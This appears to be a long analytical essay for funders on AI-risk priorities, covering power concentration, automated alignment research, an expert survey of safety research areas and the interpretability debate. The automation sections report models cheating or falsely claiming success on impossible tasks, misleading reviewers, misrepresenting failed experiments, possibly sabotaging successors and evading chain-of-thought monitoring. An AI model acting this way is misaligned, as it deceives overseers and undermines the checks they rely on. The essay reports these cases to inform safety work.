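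Nobody can measure this value, and people choose it largely based on their ethical views. Someone who thinks a free, peaceful and rich world is nearly as good as any other will choose a high number, while someone who thinks most of the possible good lies in settling other star systems wisely may choose a very low one. A large possible gain also doesn't mean that the next grant could achieve much of it.

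Most of the work MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest would keep options open. For example, countries could agree not to send missions beyond the solar system without broad international consent, and developers could design AI advisers that question leaders' opinions instead of flattering the leaders. Work on space law is appealing because few people in the field are thinking about superintelligence, and in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new space agreements by around 2027. The last important agreement had lasted nearly 60 years. But nobody knows whether a rule about asteroid mining would restrain a country that had become far stronger than all the others.

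### How well the wider list holds up

Some of these problems are still vague. *New 80k problem profile* describes the guide to extreme power concentration as only an interim overview. Some people who worry about deliberate power grabs mainly fear one by the head of an AI company, while others fear one by a head of state. The difference affects policy, because stronger government control makes a power grab by a company head harder but may make one by a head of state easier. But AI safety was also vague before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave engineers a list of problems to study. Vagueness is therefore a better reason to start with small research grants than to fund nothing.

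Critics can also say that there is little useful work to pay for. Lukas Finnveden, one of the three researchers behind the work on coups, had already published a list of projects other than alignment in January 2024. It covers these areas:

- **Governing very fast technological growth**, including preparing for the decisions that such growth would force on governments.
- **Public reasoning**, such as using AI to help people find out what is true.
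- **Digital minds**, including research on their possible sentience and rights.
- **Backup plans**, which aim to make the outcome less bad if AI systems turn out to be misaligned.
- **Cooperative AI**, which aims to help AI systems and the people they represent avoid destructive conflicts.

Many of the ideas are research questions, and even a good answer would matter only if a government or company acted on it. Audits for secret loyalties are closer to ordinary technical work, so a funder who wants quick, checkable results could start there.

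The most serious objection is that much of this work achieves nothing if alignment fails. The formula for marginal value gives a rough sense of how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment and 50 on power concentration, and the two problems are equally tractable. Neglect alone would make an extra person on power concentration 20 times as valuable, but that has to be multiplied by the chance that alignment succeeds. The table shows how important solving power concentration must be, relative to solving alignment, for the extra person to do more good there.

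| Chance that alignment succeeds | If equally tractable | If only a tenth as tractable |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | More than 6% as important | More than 63% as important |
| 50% | More than 10% as important | More than equally important |
| 20% | More than 25% as important | More than 2.5 times as important |

Pessimism about alignment is therefore a weak argument against working on power concentration when there are promising projects, but a strong one when there are few. The table also slightly understates the case for this work, because people could use AI to seize power before AI could take over by itself. Finnveden's backup plans don't depend on alignment succeeding, since they help only if it fails.

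Advocates of alignment first also fear that a longer list will dilute the effort. Moving 50 people from alignment to power concentration would shrink the first field by 5% and double the second, which seems a small loss. Many of the people joining the newer fields would be lawyers, economists or diplomats who would never have worked on alignment. Dilution is a greater risk for experienced managers and for political attention, because a minister may accept only one of ten requests from AI safety groups.

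Concentrating on alignment alone can also make other problems worse. For example, a single national AI project might have more time for safety because it had no rivals to beat, but it would give enormous power to whoever ran it. MacAskill and Moorhouse still think AI takeover gets less attention than it should, so they aren't asking funders to abandon alignment. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) suggests that work on AI-enabled power grabs might be even more important than work on AI takeover because it is so neglected, though it says the problem may turn out to be less pressing as more people study it.

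### What funders have done

Two calls for proposals in 2026 show funders moving beyond alignment, though with fairly small sums. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, which closed in August, offered $10–30 million for work on how AI could change health and incomes, especially in poorer countries. It excluded catastrophic risks, which were left to a separate fund, and projects that simply use AI as a tool in medicine or teaching.

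Coefficient thinks AI might speed up the discovery of drugs much more than their testing and distribution. Clinical trial centres in countries that have few of them might therefore be a good investment now. AI might also take over call-centre and outsourced software work, which has helped some poorer countries grow, and reduce the wages their governments tax. The foundation's examples of possible grants include a quarterly survey of workers in these industries and research on other sources of tax revenue for these countries. It says it is very unlikely to fund research without a clear path to impact.

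Astralis Foundation ran the other call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, with Macroscopic Ventures. It offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and closed in October. The funders use "middle powers" to mean countries such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which are unlikely to build the most advanced AI but supply chips, capital, talent or diplomatic help. They invited projects that would help these countries gain bargaining power, use it to make AI safer, and bring the United States and China closer to agreement. This could reduce both the risk of AI takeover and the risk that one country or company gains power that nobody else can check.

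The two calls together offered at most about $40 million, roughly 2% of what the thirteen grantmakers in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. Coefficient's call fits best under "abundance" on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list, and Astralis's comes closest to concentration of power. Neither mainly targets gradual loss of influence or the moral status of AI systems, so a donor could still find plenty of neglected work in those two areas.

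## Which problems can be left to future AI systems

Much of the work on the wider list is research, and AI systems may soon do research better and more cheaply than people. A funder could then ignore some problems until AI can work on them and spend her money on those that can't wait.

### The case for postponing

Suppose a study costs $1 million today, and in three years AI will be able to do an equally good one for $25,000. If nobody needs the answer before then, paying for the study today wastes $975,000. If someone might need it sooner, the funder should pay for it now only when:

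chance that the need comes before the help × value of the answer > money saved by waiting

If the answer is worth $10 million, she should pay now when that chance is above roughly 10%. If she waits, she can spend the $1 million on another problem straight away.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI soon becomes much better at finding new drugs, searching for drug candidates by hand today will help only the patients who benefit before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect nanotechnology to arrive late enough that most preparation for it can wait, though they want a few people to learn the subject now because it could affect other problems.

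### When waiting fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe three conditions under which a problem needs work now, even if AI could do that work better later.

One reason not to leave a problem to future AI systems is that it may arise before they can help with it. For example, AI might damage public debate before anyone can use AI to repair it.

Another reason to work on a problem now is that the chance to solve it disappears early. Countries are now setting rules for autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones their armies build later. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of having all of it, so both could gain by promising to share, but once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to make that promise.

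The third condition is that preparation takes years no matter how capable AI becomes, as when countries negotiate a treaty or officials learn a new subject. The table shows how the conditions apply to two problems.

| Question | Searching for drug candidates | Preventing a seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| Does the problem arise before AI can help? | Partly. People are ill now, but much better search tools may come soon | Yes. Someone could seize power using AI well short of superintelligence, and would then control the systems that came later |
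| Does the chance to solve it disappear early? | No. Researchers can still find next year the drug they missed this year | Yes. People agree on limits most easily before they know who would gain by breaking them |
| Does preparation take years whatever AI can do? | No, although testing the drugs does | Yes. Passing laws and replacing political leaders or company heads takes time |

The search for drug candidates can therefore mostly be left to future AI systems, but work to prevent a seizure of power can't wait. A single field can contain both kinds of work. For example, drug trials take years, so Coefficient Giving's interest in clinical trial centres makes sense by this standard.

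The test doesn't show whether early work would achieve anything. For example, a promise between the United States and China to share power meets the conditions, but both countries may be unwilling to make it. Whether a problem can wait also depends on when AI will be able to help. Delaying the search for drugs by three years might do little harm, but delaying it by fifteen would lead to many deaths, and forecasts of transformative AI differ by at least that much.

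### Making the help arrive sooner

Funders can also make AI useful for a particular problem sooner by paying people to collect training data, write well-defined questions for the model, or build software that helps it use its abilities. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that gaining even a few months could be enormously valuable once progress is very fast, since the help might then arrive before the problem does.

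They are especially interested in AI tools that help people make decisions, because better decisions would help with nearly every other problem, including unforeseen ones. Their examples include assistants that check claims during a conversation, forecasting systems, policy advisers and negotiators. In a negotiation, two rivals could each give their secrets to an AI delegate. The delegates would work out a deal, report only its terms and forget everything else, so neither rival would have to reveal its secrets to the other.

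There is some evidence that such tools can improve people's reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But a system that can do this can probably also persuade people of things that are false.

Good tools also achieve little if decision-makers can't or won't use them. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in March 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best public models. Politicians choose human advisers partly for their loyalty, so they may prefer an AI adviser that agrees with them. Companies will build many forecasting and research tools without philanthropic funding because customers will pay for them. Philanthropic money probably does more when it funds tools with few paying customers,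 such as those for negotiating treaties, or helps governments adopt AI tools safely.

### Handing over safety research

People can't leave alignment for a superintelligence to solve, because they would have to trust the system before knowing whether it was safe. But they might be able to leave much of the work to the weaker systems that come before it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes such a plan in order to criticise it. Researchers first confirm that an AI system is not scheming, meaning that it is not strategically pursuing a hidden goal. They then use many copies of it to help study a slightly more capable successor. If the evidence shows that the successor isn't scheming either, it joins the research and helps assess the next system. Joe Carlsmith, Joshua Clymer and Jan Leike have proposed similar plans.

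At first, AI would write code, run experiments and look for bad behaviour in other models. People would set the goals, judge whether results hold outside the experiments, and decide whether the evidence justifies releasing a system. Later, AI would also invent new lines of research and write the safety assessments. People would then be in much the same position as a funding body reading its grantees' reports.

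Which problems can be left to future AI systems depends heavily on the order in which AI gains different research skills. Capabilities researchers can train a model, measure it on a benchmark and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely find out whether a powerful model would seize control by giving it the chance, so they rely on indirect signs such as honesty tests. AI will therefore probably become good at capabilities research first, and the systems that need checking may improve faster than the methods for checking them. This is a reason to pay now for data and tests that would make AI better at safety research.

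### How well AI does research now

Researchers at Anthropic have already automated some narrow alignment problems. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine AI agents to find ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. The problem resembles that of people supervising machines smarter than themselves. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

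(student's result − weak teacher's result) ÷ (student's result if trained on correct answers − weak teacher's result)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student reaches 75% accuracy, when it would have reached 80% with correct answers, the score is 0.75. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

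The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another of their methods failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they adapted the method poorly.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a wider set of ten faults to fix, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model, and each attempt could use about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the results on several benchmarks whose test questions the agents never saw. It rejected methods that made the model significantly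 worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On each of the seven faults the researchers covered, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

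The comparison was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. But the agents' use of the model cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for each researcher.

The two experiments led to different conclusions about how much guidance AI needs. In April, agents did much better when each started from a different research direction, because agents without one soon converged on the same few ideas. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing directions was the only meaningful part people still played in that research. In August, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. But people still chose the faults and the benchmarks, and so determined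 what counted as success.

Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to having one system align its successor. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten faults in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution scored 65% on an automated audit. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only those ten faults. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

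#### Less clearly defined work

AI does worse on the varied work of a research organisation. In November 2026 Epoch AI, which gathers data on AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is worrying in a system that might review safety research.

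The 82% average is the share of the requirements for a good piece of work that the models met, not the share of a researcher's work that AI can replace. One serious mistake can make the work useless even if it meets most of the requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from an October round with older models. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. By contrast, Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt.

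Epoch also tested whether AI can invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This test also had a measurable goal, so clear scoring is not enough to make AI a good researcher. The test set a harder standard than Chen and colleagues did, because the agents had to match a finished method instead of an untested idea.

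### Mistakes that nobody notices

The main objection to automating safety research is that people may not recognise when the research is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI could produce a convincing but false safety assessment even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research depends on judgements that people often get wrong, such as how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour in real use. If developers train AI to produce research that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss.

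AI may also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment the first clear evidence of a mistake could be a dangerous system that is already in use.

Many studies together offer less protection than they seem to if they share an assumption that could be false. Suppose ten studies would each miss a scheming model half the time. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in 1,000 cases. But suppose they all rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and all miss the scheming if that assumption is false. If it has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten miss the scheming is just over 10%, about a hundred times higher. Studies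 by copies of one AI system are especially likely to share such assumptions.

Models already misrepresent their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%. In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an old method, hoping to score higher by chance, but eight attempts involved misleading the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. The true number may be higher, because 39 includes only the cases the monitoring caught. Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the cases, so it may have had the same blind spots in both roles.

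A misaligned model could also do bad research on purpose, for example by hiding a flaw in its successor. Bowkis and colleagues leave sabotage aside, but their version of the plan works only if the first system isn't scheming. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and warn that one that tried harder could select favourable results or tamper with the scoring.

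Supporters of automation can reply that human research is also full of errors, and that waiting for people to do it all could leave the work unfinished when superintelligence arrives. They can also limit AI to problems where methods can be tested against a benchmark chosen by people. Wen and colleagues argue that this would free human researchers for vaguer and riskier questions. But this approach doesn't help with dangers that have no benchmark yet, and benchmarks can be misleading. On the mathematics problems, Wen and colleagues' agents found that the most common answer was often correct, which let them score well without solving the problem they had been given.

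Researchers can also measure how good their checks are. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team use an AI to hide errors in a set of research papers while another team, also with AI assistance, tries to find them. This would test defences against both honest mistakes and sabotage. They also suggest having an AI work on research problems that people have solved since its training ended, so that reviewers know the right answers.

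These replies are good enough to justify automating well-measured research now, but not yet to justify letting AI decide whether its own successor is safe, because that decision depends on the judgements people find hardest to check.

### Resolution's bet on theory

The alignment organisation Resolution hopes that mathematics will make automated research easier to check. Two of its founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* with two other researchers. They and a third founder from the AI Security Institute, Alex Holness-Tofts, joined with Timaeus, a group that studies alignment using a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn.

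They think that most safety work at AI companies produces methods that work but doesn't explain when those methods will fail. With a theory, researchers can predict the result of an experiment before running it, so they can catch a false result through either the mathematics or the experiment. Theory may also suit current AI particularly well. Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving for 80,000 Hours, explains that models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and verify proofs. When the founders launched the organisation, they cited AI's recent disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős as a sign that such work had become possible.

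One of their aims is to prove that a training method, such as debate between AI systems, would make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare given enough time and data. They don't expect to prove this for real neural networks, so their proofs will rest on simplifying assumptions, and they will need experiments to test how closely those assumptions hold. These assumptions are the weakest point of the strategy, because a computer can check that a proof is correct but not that its assumptions describe a real system. The founders accept that people still have to choose which theorems and experiments are worthwhile, and that the best human researchers are much better at this than current models.

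Coefficient Giving's grant guarantees Resolution $108 million, with another $52 million depending on its hiring and its need for computing power. The money will pay for researchers, the use of AI models and small to medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs. The founders want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. They admit they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers at other organisations, and write that they are "not confident that automation will work in time".

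The grant could still be worthwhile if the founders find no way to align superintelligence. A proof that a popular approach can't work would let funders move their money elsewhere and could strengthen the case for slowing AI development. The founders decided against joining an AI company partly because they can warn people more loudly from outside if they find only obstacles.

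## Choosing among technical safety directions

A funder who chooses technical safety research still has dozens of directions to choose from. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution funds mathematical theory about training methods such as debate. Other specialists would prioritise testing, monitoring or security, and some think too many researchers have already gone in the wrong direction.

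### What 53 experts thought promising

For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, grouped into 20 categories. They invited 515 people, mainly researchers who had written important papers on those areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. About half were academics, and most of the others worked for companies or nonprofits. The respondents chose the categories they knew best and gave 546 assessments, about ten per person but only five per area.

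Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. They left out 29 areas that had too few ratings and ranked the other 76.

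The score has no separate factor for neglectedness, unlike the usual formula for the value of the next dollar. But the tractability question partly covers it, because $10 million usually achieves more in a field with little funding.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People who rated importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
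| 2 | Tests of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Tests of cyber skills | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 6 | Detecting abilities that models hide or nobody has measured | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
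| 7 | Tests for groups of interacting agents | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| 8 | Security of groups of interacting agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 7 |
| 9 | Quantifying cyber threats from advanced abilities | 4.25 | 4.25 | 18.06 | 4 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 | 4.00 | 18.00 | 4 |
| 32 | Debate between AI systems | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
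| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 11 |
| 74 | Theory of why oversized networks learn well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |
| 75 | Theory of which solutions training methods favour | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
| 76 | Theory of how training searches for a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Most of the survey's top ten areas would help people notice dangerous abilities before they cause harm, while the theory of deep learning came last. Outside funding may be especially useful for finding hidden abilities, because a developer trying to meet a regulatory standard can have reason to understate what its model can do. Every area in the category on interactions between AI agents ranked in the top 30.

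Debate, one of the methods Resolution wants to study, ranked 32nd. That isn't strong evidence against the grant, because respondents judged what $10 million would achieve in two years, and Resolution may receive sixteen times as much.

The amount of funding matters even more for security. Respondents thought access control very important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. They said much the same about protecting the supply chain and about keeping outsiders from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest security programmes that run for two to five years with more than $10 million, perhaps with government money. A small foundation could reasonably leave this work to others, but the low promise scores are a weak reason for a large one to skip it, because respondents were judging what $10 million would achieve.

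#### Where the experts split

The raters disagreed sharply about some areas, which the averages don't show. O'Brien and colleagues measured this disagreement by the variance, which is zero when everyone gives the same rating and about 4 when half the group answers 1 and half answers 5. Averaged over importance and tractability, the variance was only 0.29 for detecting hidden abilities, but 2.80, the highest of all, for building AI systems whose safety people can formally verify. A funder who saw only the latter area's average ratings, 3.92 and 3.33, might think it mildly promising, but some of the twelve raters thought very highly of it and others thought it nearly hopeless.

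The second-largest disagreement, at 2.56, was over the analysis of features and circuits, the parts researchers try to break a neural network into. Data centre security came third. The five areas with the strongest agreement all involved evaluating or monitoring models, or checking that interpretability methods work.

#### How much weight the ranking can bear

The exact ranks mean very little. Forecasting emergent abilities came first because all three people who rated its importance gave it a 5. If one more person had answered "neutral", it would have tied for fourth. O'Brien and colleagues had hoped for more respondents and advise readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

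Researchers may also have overrated their own fields, which nobody can check because the survey was anonymous. But this bias can't explain the whole pattern, because the people who chose to rate deep learning theory presumably knew it well and still put it last.

The scale also measures how strongly people agree, rather than how much risk the work would remove. A respondent could strongly agree that two areas would each reduce the risk significantly while expecting one to remove a hundred times as much as the other. The top score is only about four and a half times the bottom one, so dividing a budget in proportion to the scores could give far too much to weak areas. The definition of severe harm covers both a disaster that kills 101 people and one that kills everybody, which makes the ranking less useful to donors who mainly fear extinction.

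A missing area may still be promising. All the areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy dropped out because too few people rated them. Two of the missing areas, methods for preventing concentration of power and tests of whether AI can automate AI research, matter a great deal to the arguments about advanced AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic has since addressed the second.

The ranking is also incomplete and out of date. Respondents proposed 16 directions that were not on the list, and funding has grown several-fold since they answered. If much of the new money went to testing, another $10 million there would achieve less than it would have in early 2025. One respondent worried that the top-ranked area, research on forecasting what AI models will be able to do, would help companies build more capable models.

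### A consensus without a ranking

Many experts can agree on a list of priorities more easily than on an order. In 2025, a conference in Singapore brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries, including researchers, policymakers and company leaders. They built on an international scientific report on AI safety chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and the result was the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Singaporean officials describe its three areas in *Strengthening global AI Safety*:

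- **Assessing risk.** Researchers would develop precise, repeatable measurements of what AI systems do and could do, and make it easier for outsiders to audit them.
- **Building trustworthy systems.** This covers specifying how a system should behave, designing it to behave that way, and verifying that it does.
- **Control after deployment.** Here the aim is to monitor AI systems and intervene when they go wrong. The area also includes research on helping society adapt to the changes AI brings.

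Experts from rival countries probably found these areas easy to accept because the list commits no government to anything, whether funding, laboratory inspections or limits on what anyone builds. Rivals also gain from much of the same research. If scientists in one country find a reliable way to detect that a model can help make a biological weapon, people elsewhere are safer too, and the test does little to help a competitor build a stronger model. Cooperation is harder in the second area, where the research also improves products.

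Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI) has since published a second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The institute has also cooperated with its South Korean counterpart on assessing risk, testing AI agents on 12 realistic tasks, such as customer service. They found that an agent could complete a task and still mishandle private data. Participants from 14 countries in the Asia-Pacific also looked for data leaks in AI apps and found weaker protection in some languages. Work on leaks is a modest start because no country wants them, whereas joint tests for military uses or loss of control would require much more trust.

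The organisers wanted to prioritise research, but their list is so broad that readers must still make the hardest choices. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither the Singapore Consensus nor the other surveys of the field rank research directions. Their own results suggest that the three areas differ greatly in how promising they are for a small grant. Tests of dangerous abilities, in the first area, took several of the top places, and monitoring agents, in the third, came fourth. Formal verification, in the second, came 54th. If the organisers had ranked the areas, they would have implied that some participants' work mattered less, and might have lost those participants' support.

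A funder can still use the list to look for gaps. If all her grants go to testing, for example, she can ask who is funding work on how to intervene when a test finds a problem. But she can't tell from the list whether filling that gap would do more good than funding another test.

### What two funders chose

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is looking for scientific explanations of model behaviour. Its paper *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) compares developing advanced AI to alchemy, because developers add data and computing power and hope that good behaviour will follow. The organisation's main concern is that models can behave well in training for the wrong reasons. A model might learn to win users' approval instead of helping them, or to pass safety tests instead of being safe, and would then behave as intended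 only until conditions changed.

The agenda has three aims, each addressing a different part of that problem. The first is to understand why models learn such substitutes and predict when they will cause trouble. The second is to develop tests that predict behaviour in real use, and training methods that change what a model learns and not only what it says. The third is to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors, and to prevent groups of AI agents from causing harm together, as when two agents might learn to hide each other's mistakes from the person checking them.

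Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) starts from the harm it wants to prevent. Its *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions for the Alignment Project. The first, about control, is how to stop AI systems from doing things that threaten collective security, even if they try to. The second, about alignment, is how to design systems that don't try. A proposal can qualify under either question, so the fund doesn't depend on researchers solving alignment in time.

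UK AISI arranges the detailed questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that researchers new to alignment can easily find their own field. It warns that some topics are described at greater length only because the institute or its partners have already worked on them. An applicant who took length as a sign of importance would therefore misjudge what the institute wants.

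Both funders are more willing to pay for basic science than the survey would suggest. Schmidt asks why models settle on one solution when many would fit the training data, and which theories about this hold up in practice. A closely related area came 75th of 76 in the survey. A foundation can reasonably disagree with three raters, particularly if it can wait longer than two years for results. The areas rated highest in the survey, such as testing whether models can help with weapons, also have other sponsors. AI companies and the AI Security Institute's own staff run such tests.

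The funders differ most over the role of theory in research on supervising very capable systems. Schmidt Sciences notes that most of this research has been theoretical and that models are now good enough for experiments, so it wants to test when the proposed methods work and when they fail. Resolution starts from mathematical proofs. The approaches complement each other because researchers can use proofs to decide which failures to look for and experiments to find where a proof's assumptions fail.

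Neither agenda specifies how much of the budget each question should get. Both funders also accept proposals on questions they haven't listed. Applicants' interests will therefore influence where the money goes, and a popular subject may attract more good proposals simply because more people already work on it.

### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's internal workings, has been one of the most popular subjects in technical safety. Developers train a neural network without designing its individual parts, so at first nobody knows how it produces its answers. But developers can see every simulated neuron and connection. *The Story So Far*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the hope that researchers could find the circuits responsible for dishonesty, bias or invented facts, and then redesign them. If that worked,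 people could check whether a model was deceiving them without trusting anything it wrote.

Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) lists it among the three largest kinds of technical safety work, by number of both organisations and staff. Yet Nanda told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead, because he saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what an AI system is thinking.

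In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to choosing safety problems that their skills could help solve. They now judge progress by proxy tasks, which are experiments on current models that stand in for a more important future problem. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda cites Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises when it is being tested. This research is useful now because a model that recognises a test might behave well only until the test is over.

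The survey from early 2025 had already found something similar. Here are its results for interpretability:

| Research area | Rank of 76 | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| How language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 12 | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| Changing training to make models easier to interpret | 27 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
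| Developmental interpretability | 50 | 3.75 | 3.29 |
| Foundations of interpretability | 55 | 3.38 | 3.43 |
| Analysis of features and circuits | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 |

Experts agreed closely that researchers should check and apply existing methods. On average, they were much less keen on breaking models down into circuits, and they were much more divided about it.

#### Did it cost the field too much talent?

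In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (May 2026) thanked people who had taken on ambitious safety research that might never succeed. He thought that jobs and funding favour safer projects. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, replied that mechanistic interpretability was "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall", because its researchers could have done something more useful. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse. He wished researchers had either turned to practical problems earlier or been much more careful about claiming progress towards their ambitious goal. He was still glad that people had pursued the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work, which was also a long shot.

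Whether Shlegeris is right depends on what the researchers would have done otherwise. Suppose 200 people work on interpretability, and half of them joined AI safety only because interpretability attracted them. The field then lost 100 people from other safety work and gained 200 in interpretability. It came out worse only if each of the 100 would have done more than twice as much good elsewhere. In general, interpretability cost the field more than it contributed if:

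share who would have done other safety work × value of that work ÷ value of interpretability work > 1

Nobody has good figures for any of these quantities. Shlegeris's claim is more plausible if interpretability attracted experienced researchers already in the field than if it mostly brought in newcomers. His own laboratory studies control, which could use many of the same people, so he knows one alternative first-hand but also has reason to rate it highly.

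Braun, who works on interpretability, defended part of the field in the same thread. He considers some interpretability work ambitious and valuable, along with the theory of deep learning and the theory of how agents reason. But he regards applying a known tool to a new problem, or slightly improving the tool, as incremental. This distinction matters for judging the downside, because a grand aim can attract many people to a field where most of them then work on small improvements.

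He guessed that he favors ambitious work over incremental work more strongly than the person he was answering does. He considers a project ambitious if it aims at a fundamental problem and could suddenly improve people's ability to guide AI. Most attempts at such problems fail even when they are worth making, so a record of failed projects is hard to interpret. The history of science offers some support for his view, since Newton could hardly have explained in advance how engineers would use mechanics. But safety researchers may have to finish their work within ten years to prevent a catastrophe, and Newton faced no such deadline.

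#### Anthropic changes its priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to concentrate on fully understanding how neural networks work, but now favours research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully understanding a model's mechanisms has proved difficult.

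One reason is that models are revealing less of their thinking. Developers have often watched for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If this continues, people will have to examine a model's internal workings to find out what it is doing.

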